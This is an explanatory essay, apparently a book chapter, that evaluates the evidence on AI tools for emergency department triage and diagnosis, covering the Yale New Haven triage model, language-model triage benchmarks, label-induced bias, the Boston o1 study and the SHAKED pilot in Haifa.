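3. Otherwise, estimate how many types of resource they will need, such as blood tests, a scan or drugs into a vein. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5.
4. If a level 3 patient has dangerous vital signs, consider level 2.

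Levels 3 to 5 of the Emergency Severity Index are based on how many resources a patient is likely to need, so they measure urgency only indirectly. Several different blood tests count as one resource, and medication given as a tablet counts as none.

The level also affects where patients go. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues explain in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* that high-risk patients are seen immediately, while departments commonly send those at levels 4 and 5 to a fast track that may not need a bed. Level 3 patients typically wait longest. A nurse who cautiously rates a minor injury at level 3 may therefore make that patient wait longer.

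### Ratings that are too low or too high

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. Under-triage harms the patient being rated, who may get worse in the waiting room, while over-triage mostly harms other people.

Suppose five patients are waiting at 6 pm for one doctor, who spends 20 minutes on each. The doctor sees them by triage level, and by order of arrival within a level. The first to arrive is a man with toothache who rates his pain nine out of ten while scrolling through his phone. A nurse would probably put him at level 4, because staff using the scale are supposed to check reported pain against what they observe. Software that receives only the pain score might put him at level 2. The table shows each patient's wait in minutes if all the levels are right, and with three different mistakes.

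| Patient, in order of arrival | Correct level | No mistake | Toothache rated 2 | Chest pain rated 4 | Wrist rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toothache | 4 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Chest pain | 2 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Abdominal pain and fever | 3 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Repeated vomiting | 3 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Sprained wrist | 4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

With any one of these mistakes, the software still rates four of the five patients correctly, an accuracy of 80 percent. The mistake about the wrist changes nothing. The mistake about chest pain makes a woman who may be having a heart attack wait an hour. Rating the toothache as too urgent makes three sicker people wait an extra 20 minutes each, although the software rated all three correctly.

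The waits add up to 200 minutes in every column, so over-triage here only moves an hour of waiting from the man with toothache to patients for whom waiting is riskier. In a real department the total would probably rise, because a level 2 patient may get a monitored bed and tests that someone with toothache doesn't need.

### An AI triage tool at three hospitals

The best evidence that AI can help with triage comes from three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven health system in Connecticut. Taylor and colleagues first reported the results in 2025, and Levin and colleagues later used the same data to estimate the financial effects. The tool is a set of machine learning models, one set for each hospital, and doesn't use a language model. From age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and existing medical problems, it predicts three things:

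- critical care, meaning that the patient goes to intensive care or dies in hospital
- emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the emergency department
- admission to hospital

The tool recommends level 1 or 2 when a patient's risk of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough. For everyone else, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the chance of admission. The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with the reasons in plain words, and the nurse can choose another level.

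The hospitals started using the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. Taylor and colleagues compared visits in the 180 days before each hospital started with visits in the 180 days after, 174,648 visits in total.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
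| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

After adjusting for other differences between the periods, the researchers attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool. The number of patients in the top two levels hardly changed. Most of the shift was from level 3 to the fast-track levels, which makes sense if nurses had been using level 3 for patients they weren't sure about.

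The tool had some of the advantages of the Swedish ambulance advice. Nurses already had to choose a level, and the recommendation arrived while they were choosing, so considering it took little extra work. The study also measured time in the department for all patients, which is closer to checking the whole unit than anything in the Copenhagen or San Diego studies. However, shorter stays aren't necessarily safer. Levin and colleagues cite the original study as a promising sign for accuracy as well as flow, but the counts above can't show whether more of the patients who ended up in intensive care had started at level 4 or 5.

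A before-and-after comparison measures a change but can't show how much of it would have happened without the tool. That matters here because the first hospital's "before" period began in November 2020, when many people were avoiding hospitals because of Covid-19. Some of the later visits may have been by people with minor problems who were no longer staying away.

Levin and colleagues credit the tool with making room for the extra patients. Their figures imply that 1,940 people in the first period and 1,985 in the second left before staff had decided what to do with them, so the increase came from more arrivals rather than fewer people leaving early. A faster department might attract patients, but recovery from the pandemic seems at least as likely an explanation.

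Milder patients probably don't explain the whole result. Even if all 7,840 extra visits were for minor problems, they would account for only about 63 percent of the increase at levels 4 and 5. The number at level 3 also fell by 4,478, which extra arrivals can't explain. The median stay got shorter while the departments got busier, although busier departments would normally mean longer stays. The tool probably helped patients move through faster, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Since the hospitals started using the tool at different times, comparing those that had it with those still waiting for it would give a better estimate.

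Danaher, whose subsidiary Radiometer sells the tool, funded the financial study and employed several of its authors, and two of them are entitled to royalties.

A randomised study would avoid most of the problems with timing. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, randomised 18,000 adults equally among AI-supported triage and two standard scales, the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester Triage System. The odds of dying in the department were 61 percent lower with AI than with the Manchester scale (odds ratio 0.39, 95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47).

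That is a very large effect for a change in how staff sort patients. If the interval comes from a simple comparison of 6,000 patients per group, about 6 percent of the Manchester group must have died in the emergency department, where the usual figure is well under 1 percent. Until someone explains the discrepancy or repeats the study elsewhere, the result shouldn't count for much. Hong, Crowder and colleagues describe the effect of such tools on clinical outcomes as still poorly defined in *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, which seems right.

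### Language models on real triage records

Early results for language models looked very good. Becker's Hospital Review's *Can AI triage emergency room patients?* describes a 2024 study that gave 10,000 pairs of emergency visits to OpenAI's GPT-4 and asked which patient in each pair had the more severe condition. It was right 89 percent of the time. On a subset of 500 pairs, it scored 88 percent and physicians scored 86 percent. But the test used notes that staff wrote after triage, so a nurse choosing a triage level wouldn't have them yet.

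Models also score well on written cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, assessed 50 invented cases three times each. They chose the correct urgency class from three options 89 percent of the time. Half of the cases were emergencies, and the models received each case as a finished description.

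Models score lower on the records that triage staff produce. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026) tested seven models on 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, where emergency physicians had assigned the triage levels. DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best, matching the physician's level 61.7 percent of the time. The others were Gemini 2.5, Qwen 3, Grok 4.0 and two versions of GPT-5, one of which performed poorly on every measure. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those from the urology test, because part of the difference comes from having five options instead of three.

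Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, used every adult who walked into a German university emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024, 16,107 visits in all. They compared each model's level with the nurse's using quadratic-weighted kappa, which allows for agreement by chance and penalises large disagreements more:

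Kappa = 1 − (observed squared disagreement ÷ squared disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The results ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. The best model in Thessaloniki scored about 0.47 on the same measure.

Kappa is better than plain accuracy here because it counts a two-level mistake as four times as bad as a one-level mistake. In the invented queue, it would correctly penalise the wrist error least. But it penalises rating toothache at 2 instead of 4 as much as rating chest pain at 4 instead of 2. It also penalises a mistake between levels 2 and 3 as much as one between 4 and 5, although only the first is likely to leave someone in danger.

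In reproducibility tests, the models' output also varied substantially in 23 percent of cases, so a nurse who re-entered a patient's details might get different advice. Most models were overconfident. The average gap between their stated confidence and their accuracy ranged from about 10 to 36 percentage points. The models agreed poorly with nurses about whether to send patients to the emergency department or an urgent care practice, with no kappa above 0.30.

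Only one method, which asked a model the scale's questions one at a time, came close to 0.75. The prompt file, which matches this study, lists the model as GPT-5.1. Benning and colleagues conclude that this kind of structure mattered more than the choice of model. All the named models tested on real records date from 2025, so current ones may well do better, but a newer model can't supply a vital sign that nobody measured. One example in the prompts, a patient with chest pressure and a numb left arm, includes no age or breathing rate.

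The questions in that best-scoring method also depart from the scale. A patient who needs two or more types of resource stays at level 3 even with dangerous vital signs, although a nurse should consider level 2. Suppose such a patient has a cough, a pulse of 118 and a breathing rate of 24 a minute. The model can still raise her to level 2 if it judges her to be high-risk at the earlier question, but if it doesn't, there is no later check of her vital signs to correct the mistake. A method can apparently agree well with nurses overall without this check, perhaps because few patients depend on it.

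### Whether the nurse's level is the right answer

All of these scores measure agreement with a recorded triage level, which may be wrong. Benning and colleagues say their best kappa approaches the agreement between people reported in other studies, so trained staff disagree with each other too. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, another test of language models, warns that nurses' first ratings in a widely used American dataset are prone to error. It also uses Korean records for which experts later agreed on a level. Their review should remove some careless errors, but the experts weren't present at triage and had no queue of patients waiting.

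If a triage benchmark treats nurses' ratings as the correct answers, and the nurses rate 85 of 100 patients correctly, a model that rates all 100 correctly will score only 85 percent. A model that copies every nurse's rating, including the 15 mistakes, will score 100 percent, so a hospital choosing between the two on this benchmark would buy the model that never corrects a nurse's mistake.

Scoring a triage model against what happened to patients, as was done with the Yale New Haven tool that predicts critical care, is probably better than scoring it on how closely it copies nurses' decisions.

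Good treatment can make a correct rating look wrong, just as it can make a correct estimate of cardiac arrest risk look too high. If a man with a severe infection gets antibiotics quickly because a nurse rated him at level 2, he may never need intensive care. Whether a patient gets admitted also depends on how many beds are free and on the habits of the doctor on duty.

### Fewer misses and more false alarms

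*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and digital triage. Four of them tested predictions of critical illness or deterioration in adults, with a pooled AUROC of 0.874. In the four studies that allowed a direct comparison, the AI models' AUROCs were 0.065 to 0.120 higher than those of the alternatives.

The review also estimates that, under its assumptions about prevalence and thresholds, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 visits and wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more patients. These figures are modelled and have not been observed in a working department. If the low ends of the two ranges go together, and the high ends do too, there would be three or four extra false escalations for each avoided miss.

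For a department with 200 visits a day, that means one or two extra false escalations a day and one fewer missed patient every one to four days. In the invented queue, a single false escalation shifted an hour of waiting onto sicker patients. Most departments would probably accept that to find someone who is about to collapse. They might not on a night when every monitored bed is full, and a fixed threshold doesn't account for this.

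The trade-off between finding critical patients and over-triaging others can be much steeper. The bulletin *unscheduled care april 2026* (2026) summarises a study by Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic in which nurses identified 37.2 percent of critical paediatric patients, ChatGPT 4o identified 82.9 percent and Grok 3 identified 97.7 percent. But Grok 3 had an over-triage rate of 36.3 percent, and only 37.2 percent of the children it classed as critical were. ChatGPT 4o had the better balance. Nurses recognised 59.5 percent of critical cases among children with chronic illnesses, compared with 28.3 percent among the others.

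### One added detail about a patient

Even a model that usually identifies the sicker patient can change its choice because of a remark in the notes. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes an experiment that Philip Jarrett and colleagues published in October 2026. Using emergency department records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, they paired patients who had looked about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. They asked three open-source language models which patient in each pair should have priority, and all three did well above chance when given neutral information.

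The researchers then added a detail to the record and asked the model again. Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that they ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient who would deteriorate as a frequent visitor switched the model's choice to the other patient in up to 9.4 percent of comparisons, and adding a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5 percent. The frequent-visitor label caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, though the size of the effects varied a lot between models.

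These are the worst results for each detail, and they come from pairs. In a full waiting room, a small drop in priority could put a patient behind several others.

The experiment doesn't show whether a model should ignore such details. If frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients at the same triage level, a model that ranks them slightly lower could be more accurate on average. But it would also consistently rank frequent visitors too low when they are seriously ill, and its average accuracy wouldn't show those errors.

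Jarrett and colleagues also compared neutral and stigmatising wording, and the stigmatising version did more damage every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. However, the published examples differ in more than tone. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Injecting heroin that day is a medical difference that brings a risk of overdose and serious infection, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of wording. But a model that moves such a patient down the queue is making a worse mistake than one that only reacts to an unkind phrase.

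Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful switches. But Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, report persistent biases involving combinations of patient characteristics. Jarrett advises testing each tool against real patients' outcomes before using it, because the bias varies by model.

Triage staff tend to take patients less seriously once a colleague has labelled them "frequent flyers". A second opinion is most useful when it makes mistakes on different patients than the first. If a nurse discounts a woman's pain because this is her seventeenth visit, and records that in the notes, a language model given those notes may well underrate her pain too.

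## A language model diagnosing from emergency charts in Boston

The study that makes the best case for judging medical AI by its accuracy also used triage notes as test material. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues ran it at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston, and published it in Science on 30 April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They gave a language model the charts of real emergency patients, and it named the right diagnosis, or something very close to it, more often than two experienced doctors who read the same charts.

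The model was o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients in a New Study*, Thomas Buckley, one of the researchers, calls that ancient history by the standards of machine learning. Later models are stronger, so no argument should rest on the cases o1 got wrong. It's more useful to ask what we could conclude if a model got all of them right.

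### Seventy-six patients at three points in their care

In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an earlier version of the paper, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) report that they randomly picked 80 patients from a two-week period who had been admitted from the emergency department to a general medical ward or the medical intensive care unit. The published analysis covers 76 of them. For each patient, the team copied the record's contents at triage, after the emergency doctor's assessment and on admission, without tidying the text.

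Two models (o1 and the older GPT-4o) and two senior doctors in internal medicine each listed up to five possible diagnoses at every point. Two other internists read the patient's whole record, including later visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis. They then graded the lists from zero to five without knowing where each list came from. Software had reduced each list to ranked disease names and spelled out the abbreviations so that style wouldn't reveal the source. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a model, one grader answered "can't tell" 84 percent of the time and the other 94 percent.

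The table shows the number of patients, out of 76, whose list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| | o1 | First internist | Second internist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

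The differences were statistically significant at the first two points but not at admission. With so few patients, the 95 percent confidence interval for o1's triage score runs from about 56 to 77 percent. The graders initially gave the same score to only 54 percent of the lists and settled the rest by discussion. They didn't know the source of each list, so this probably added noise without favouring the model. Having only two doctors for comparison is a bigger weakness. Their scores differed by four patients at triage and by seven at each later point, so o1's lead could have been quite a bit larger or smaller against another pair.

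Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, says in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that his main conclusion is that the model works with the messy data of a real emergency department. The results support him. In another experiment in the paper, a preview version of o1 gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 88.6 percent of 70 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, which doctors had written up for teaching. On the real charts, the figure was 67 to 82 percent. The two sets of cases differ too much for a strict comparison, but a model that relied on polished text would probably have done far worse on a triage nurse's shorthand. The transfer gap looks modest here compared with the large one for the first Epic sepsis model.

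### What the chart already contained

At triage, o1 received the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and means of arrival, along with the nurse's note, the urgency level and a presumptive diagnosis, so someone had already made a first guess. The second batch added the emergency doctor's history, examination and reasoning, plus blood results and scan reports. The third included the admitting team's assessment and plan, which normally states what they think is wrong.

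The charts o1 read already contained the treating staff's diagnoses, so o1 was giving a second opinion. The team graded the models and the two internists but not the treating staff's diagnoses, so the study doesn't show how much o1 added. It added very little if the presumptive diagnosis at triage was right for 60 percent of patients, but a lot if that diagnosis was right for only 30 percent.

The score o1 earned depends partly on the staff who wrote the chart, but the chart's contents can't explain why o1 beat the internists, who read the same text. Emergency clinicians constantly summarize patients in a few words. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) describes the "one-liner", a single sentence that sums up a patient's history and current problem, and notes that it takes real mental effort to produce. The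 writer has to decide what matters, which is difficult without some idea of what is wrong.

In a hypothetical case, a 76-year-old woman arrives with her daughter after a fall in the kitchen. The triage nurse has three minutes to assess her, and other patients are waiting.

| At the bedside | In the triage note | What the nurse lost or added |
|---|---|---|
| She says she stood up, "went a bit funny" and found herself on the floor. Her daughter thinks she tripped on the rug. | "Mechanical fall over rug" | Lost her account and adopted her daughter's |
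| She is pale and slow to answer. | "Alert" | Lost her colour and the delay |
| She takes ibuprofen every day for her knees. | "No blood thinners" | Asked about a different kind of drug |
| Her stools have been black for three days. | Nothing | Didn't ask |
| Her blood pressure is 112/70, but the upper figure is usually about 150. | "BP 112/70, pulse 98" | Lost the comparison with her usual level |
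| Her wrist is swollen and sore. | "Right wrist pain, ?fracture. Level 4" | Added a diagnosis and an urgency level |

The woman has a bleeding stomach ulcer and fainted from blood loss. "Mechanical fall" is hospital shorthand for a trip or slip rather than a collapse, so the phrase misleads the reader about the cause. Nothing in the note is careless, and the blood pressure would be normal for most people. A very good model might flag the pulse, but to diagnose an ulcer it would have to set aside the nurse's explanation of the fall.

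A second nurse might ask the patient how she felt just before she fell, and then write "faint on standing, black stools three days, daily ibuprofen". Almost any model would put bleeding at the top of its list, and so would most medical students. The same model fails on the first nurse's note and gets full marks on the second's, for the same patient, because of what the second nurse asked. The second nurse had recognised that something about the story didn't fit, much as Klein's fire commanders did. In the triage experiment Alexander describes, which drew partly on this hospital's records, adding a single label changed some of the models' choices.

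If a hospital buys such a model and then staffs triage with less experienced nurses, expecting the software to make up for their inexperience, the notes may get worse, and the model's accuracy would fall with them. A study could measure this risk by having two nurses independently write notes on the same patients and checking how often the model's list of diagnoses changes. An even easier test would be to remove the presumptive diagnosis and urgency level from the Boston charts and run o1 again.

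### What emergency physicians objected to

The study tested internists, not emergency doctors, though several headlines claimed that AI had beaten emergency doctors. Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, points this out in youcanknowthings' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*. Internists rarely have to diagnose from a triage note, and at admission, when they normally take over, o1 was no longer clearly better. NPR and TechCrunch later changed their headlines.

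She also argues that the study scored the wrong thing. An emergency doctor's first job is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them, so the doctor lists dangerous conditions ahead of more likely ones. Suppose a man has chest pain, and the doctor lists a heart attack, a clot in the lung, a torn aorta, a collapsed lung and a ruptured gullet. If he turns out to have heartburn, that list would score badly even though the doctor reasoned correctly. The effect was probably smaller in Boston than it would be in a waiting room, because every patient in the sample was ill enough to be admitted. But for the same reason, the study can't show how often the model would suggest something alarming for people who could safely have gone home.

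Panthagani would rather know how often a model misses a deadly diagnosis. The Science paper includes a similar measure, but for teaching cases rather than the 76 real patients. In 18 cases with at least one diagnosis that a doctor must not miss, the preview version of o1 typically listed 92 percent of those diagnoses from the triage information. It did not do significantly better than GPT-4, senior doctors or trainees. Eighteen cases are too few to show that all four were equally good, but the model's clear lead elsewhere in the paper did not appear on the measure that matters most at triage.

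*Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis* partly answers the complaint about internists. It compared five models with 15 junior emergency physicians on 154 real cases from a hospital in Zhejiang, China. The physicians got the main diagnosis right 77.5 percent of the time, while ChatGPT-4o and Grok 3 scored 86 percent and DeepSeek-V3 scored 90 percent. Senior emergency physicians might have done better. Still, I doubt the Boston result would disappear if someone repeated the study with emergency physicians, especially using a newer model. The objection that diagnosis from a chart is only part of the job seems much stronger to me.

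Rodman largely accepts that. In a later interview with Narang, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026), he says the basic claim is that the models' diagnostic performance holds up on real clinical data and isn't a product of artificial test cases. He says this doesn't mean that deploying a model would improve care. In his view, models are very good at combining information that a physician has selected, or at collecting it from a patient in conversation, but not at the rest of diagnosis, such as examining someone, hearing the hesitation in their voice or calling people to get missing facts.

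The paper calls the emergency experiment a proof of concept and acknowledges that emergency decisions often concern urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next. The title of the earlier version included the word "superhuman", but the published title does not.

### A second opinion with five suggestions

Rodman thinks the most obvious use for this technology is to catch doctors' errors before they cause harm. For that, the model's overall score matters less than how often it is right when the doctor is wrong, which was also the most important figure for Copenhagen's dispatchers.

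The published percentages give only a range for the number of patients whom o1 diagnosed correctly and the first internist missed. At triage, o1's list was right for 51 of the 76 patients and the internist's for 42, so that number is between nine and 34. The internist, in turn, caught between zero and 25 patients whom o1 missed. To benefit from o1, the internist would have had to read up to 380 suggestions, though many would already have been on their own list. That might be a good use of time if nine people got the right diagnosis sooner, but a worse one if every unfamiliar suggestion led to a scan.

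Doctors may also fail to use good advice when they have it. The Science paper compares o1-preview with results from earlier studies of GPT-4. On six diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent, doctors who could consult it scored 76 percent, and doctors with ordinary resources scored 74 percent. This large action gap arose without interruptions from other patients. On five cases about treatment decisions, GPT-4 scored 42 percent, doctors with access to it 41 percent, and doctors without it 34 percent. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, thinks the treatment result suggests that doctors may defer to the model without thinking for themselves. The diagnostic result suggests nearly the opposite, so we can't tell from these few cases whether doctors trust such advice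 too much or too little.

In a JAMA article described by Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors go further, arguing that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people and AI together. If so, having a person correct the AI's errors would probably make the results worse. GPT-4's diagnostic scores fit this argument. But in an emergency department, a model working "alone" from a chart still depends on the person who questioned the woman about her fall. The argument is more convincing when the software gets its information directly, as in reading a scan, than when a clinician has to decide what to write down.

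### Gathering information and knowing when to stop

In the emergency experiment, o1 considered one patient at a time, and its answers had no effect on anyone's care. It didn't choose what to ask, order tests or decide that it knew enough to act. The study therefore couldn't show how using o1 in care would affect other patients in the department or staff behaviour, or whether anyone would come to harm.

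The paper did test one small part of this. For 136 of the New England Journal cases, o1-preview was asked to propose the next test, and it chose correctly in 87.5 percent of them. But these were single decisions in cases that doctors had already written up.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO goes further by selecting tests step by step. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) describes a peer-reviewed study in which the system was more accurate than generalist physicians and chose tests with a lower estimated cost. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that it was more than twice as accurate on complex cases. These results weaken the objection that models can only diagnose after being given all the facts. However, they come from a simulation, where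 ordering many tests doesn't delay another patient's scan.

Other evidence suggests that the early stages of diagnosis are harder for models. Technology Networks reports a study in JAMA Network Open in which general-purpose models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time when given all the relevant information, but consistently did poorly at the earlier steps of reasoning. This is in tension with the Boston results, where o1 had its widest lead at triage. The studies used different tests, and the Boston model started with a nurse's presumptive diagnosis, which may explain some of the disagreement.

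Brodeur and Rodman also worked with a team that let a model question real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE with 100 people who had urgent appointments at a primary care clinic belonging to the Boston hospital. Up to five days before the appointment, each patient described their problem to AMIE in a text chat while a physician watched for anything dangerous, and no physician had to stop a chat. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 90 percent of patients. Blinded evaluators found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and those of the clinic's staff, but the staff's treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective.

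The study shows real progress on gathering information, but under easy conditions. Clinic staff had already ruled out anyone who needed emergency care, and participants had to have a single main complaint, list English as their primary language and use a computer. The woman with the ulcer might have told AMIE about her stools if she had been at home with a laptop and half an hour to spare, but probably not while faint and in pain in a busy corridor. The clinicians also received AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before each appointment, so its suggestions may have influenced the final diagnoses used to score it. The study had no comparison group and didn't test whether patients recovered better or sooner.

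Brodeur and colleagues end the Science paper by calling for prospective trials and for hospitals to monitor safety, efficiency and cost as well as diagnostic accuracy. An emergency trial would need to follow everyone in the department, including patients for whom the model gave no advice. If 20 people are waiting and the model lists five diagnoses for each, a cautious doctor has up to 100 possibilities to consider, and every scan that rules one out may delay another patient's. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, which describes a first pilot in live emergency care, reports that the model was integrated safely but that clinicians used it less and less over four weeks.

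## A language model used on shift in an emergency department

The system in that pilot, SHAKED, comes from Rambam Health Care Campus, a hospital in Haifa, Israel, where the head of neurology, Shahar Shelly, led its development. The results appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026. In Boston, o1's answers did not affect anyone's care, but doctors could consult SHAKED's advice while treating patients, so the researchers could record whether doctors looked at it.

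### What SHAKED does

SHAKED is built on several large language models. Its developers listed its functions in Technion UK's *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (2026), although the version in the study may have worked differently. It gathers a patient's medical history, compares it with similar past cases, and suggests diagnoses and treatments, which it updates whenever a new test result arrives. It recommends which patients to scan first and sends alerts to doctors' computers about patients who looked fine at triage but could soon get worse. Doctors can ask questions about a patient's record in a chat window instead of opening dozens of old visits. They review every recommendation and make the final decision.

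*AI Based Clinical Decision-Making Tool for Neurologists in the Emergency Department* (2025) describes how an earlier tool from the same hospital compared patients with past cases. The team gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a patient's findings and the five most similar cases from the hospital's records, and the model rated the likelihood of admission from 1 to 7. The team averaged five of these ratings and combined the result with two conventional statistical models. On 250 stored cases, the AUROC for predicting admission was 0.88. Three senior neurologists also reviewed 100 of the cases and agreed only slightly with one another about whom to admit (kappa 0.21).

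The developers also describe cases in which SHAKED helped. A young woman arrived with one side of her face paralysed, and staff were preparing to treat her for a stroke. An alert pointed them to a complex dental procedure two weeks earlier, and a specialist found acute gum inflammation. AFORAM's *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026), from the hospital's American supporters, credits the alert with helping her avoid an unnecessary emergency CT scan. This is a good use of software, because the procedure was in her history and neither she nor her doctor had connected it to the paralysis. But people who have just had dental work can also have strokes, and an alert like this one could delay urgent treatment if it led staff to skip the scan.

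In another case, SHAKED linked a four-month-old girl's broken thigh to an injury from a month before, which raised a suspicion of abuse. The head of the children's emergency department said staff would certainly have called a specialist and discussed the case as a team anyway. These are the developers' own examples, so they can't show how often the alerts are wrong or give doctors new information.

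### Four weeks in two units

The study followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel units of the emergency department, only one of which had SHAKED. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) gives the main results.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sampled outputs that reviewers judged appropriate | 99 of 100 |
| Adverse events found | None |
| Length of stay | 4.9 hours in both units (P = 0.99) |
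| Consultation cycle time | 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED (P = 0.077) |
| Use by doctors over the study period | Fell from 68% to 30% |
| Odds ratio for use, per extra hour on shift | 0.72 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.83) |
| Odds ratio for use in radiology consultations | 2.98 (95% interval 1.58 to 5.63) |

The developers had given a more favorable account in July, when they told Technion UK that SHAKED had cut the time to admit patients by an hour and waits for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. The study's P value implies a 95 percent confidence interval for consultation waits from about 20 minutes shorter to one minute longer, which excludes a 25-minute cut. Both figures could be right, because the developers were describing six months of use that included the children's department, perhaps with a later version. But the study is the better guide because the developers gave no comparison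 group.

Nobody seems to have randomised the patients. Syfrah (2025) reproduces a registration from Rambam that matches this study, though the registration doesn't name SHAKED. It describes an observational comparison of two wings, with length of stay as the primary outcome. If one wing had sicker patients or faster doctors, that could have hidden a real benefit or made it look as if there was one.

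The same registration used to describe a different study. In the version on MedPath's *Artificial Intelligence as a Decision Making Tool in Neurology*, all the patients were neurological, and the primary outcomes were how often the model's diagnoses and next steps were correct. The new primary outcome showed no difference, so the researchers are unlikely to have switched to it because it looked better, which is the usual concern when a primary outcome changes.

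SHAKED may have saved time even though the lengths of stay were identical. If doctors opened it for half of their patients and it saved 20 minutes each time, the unit's average stay would fall by only ten minutes. Individual stays vary by hours, so a study of this size could easily miss that difference. Length of stay also covers patients for whom nobody opened the tool, so the result is mild evidence that SHAKED didn't slow down their care. The Copenhagen and San Diego studies didn't check for this.

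### What the safety results can rule out

Reviewers found one inappropriate output in a sample of 100. The exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 5.4 percent, so the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in several thousand to about one in 20.

A reviewer can judge an output appropriate even if it isn't useful or isn't what the reviewer would have chosen. When three senior neurologists can barely agree on whom to admit, a fair reviewer will accept several different recommendations for the same patient. The result of a review also depends on what reviewers look for. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluates a language model in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, where physicians reviewed 1,469 records. The model's guidance on managing patients agreed with local guidelines in 99 percent of the records, but the same reviewers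 found an actively harmful recommendation in 7.8 percent. Of those 115 harmful recommendations, 67 ended up in the clinician's final notes. The model also helped clinicians fully remove a risk from their original notes in 118 encounters. A hospital that saw only the 99 percent figure would not have known about the harmful recommendations or the removed risks.

Finding no adverse events is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If each patient has the same small chance of harm, the probability of seeing no harm among n patients is:

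(1 − rate)ⁿ

The highest rate that the data don't rule out, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this probability 0.05. For small rates, that works out at about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The difficulty is in choosing n:

| Patients counted | n | Harm rates ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the study | 1,138 | Above about 1 in 380 |
| The SHAKED unit, if it had half of the patients | 569 | Above about 1 in 190 |
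| Patients for whom doctors opened SHAKED, if that was half of the unit | about 285 | Above about 1 in 95 |

The first row is too optimistic because patients in the other unit were not exposed to the tool. Under the second row's assumption, if SHAKED harmed one patient in 200, the study would still have had about a 6 percent chance of recording no harm, so the result doesn't quite rule out that rate. In a department with 200 visits a day, that rate would mean one patient harmed a day.

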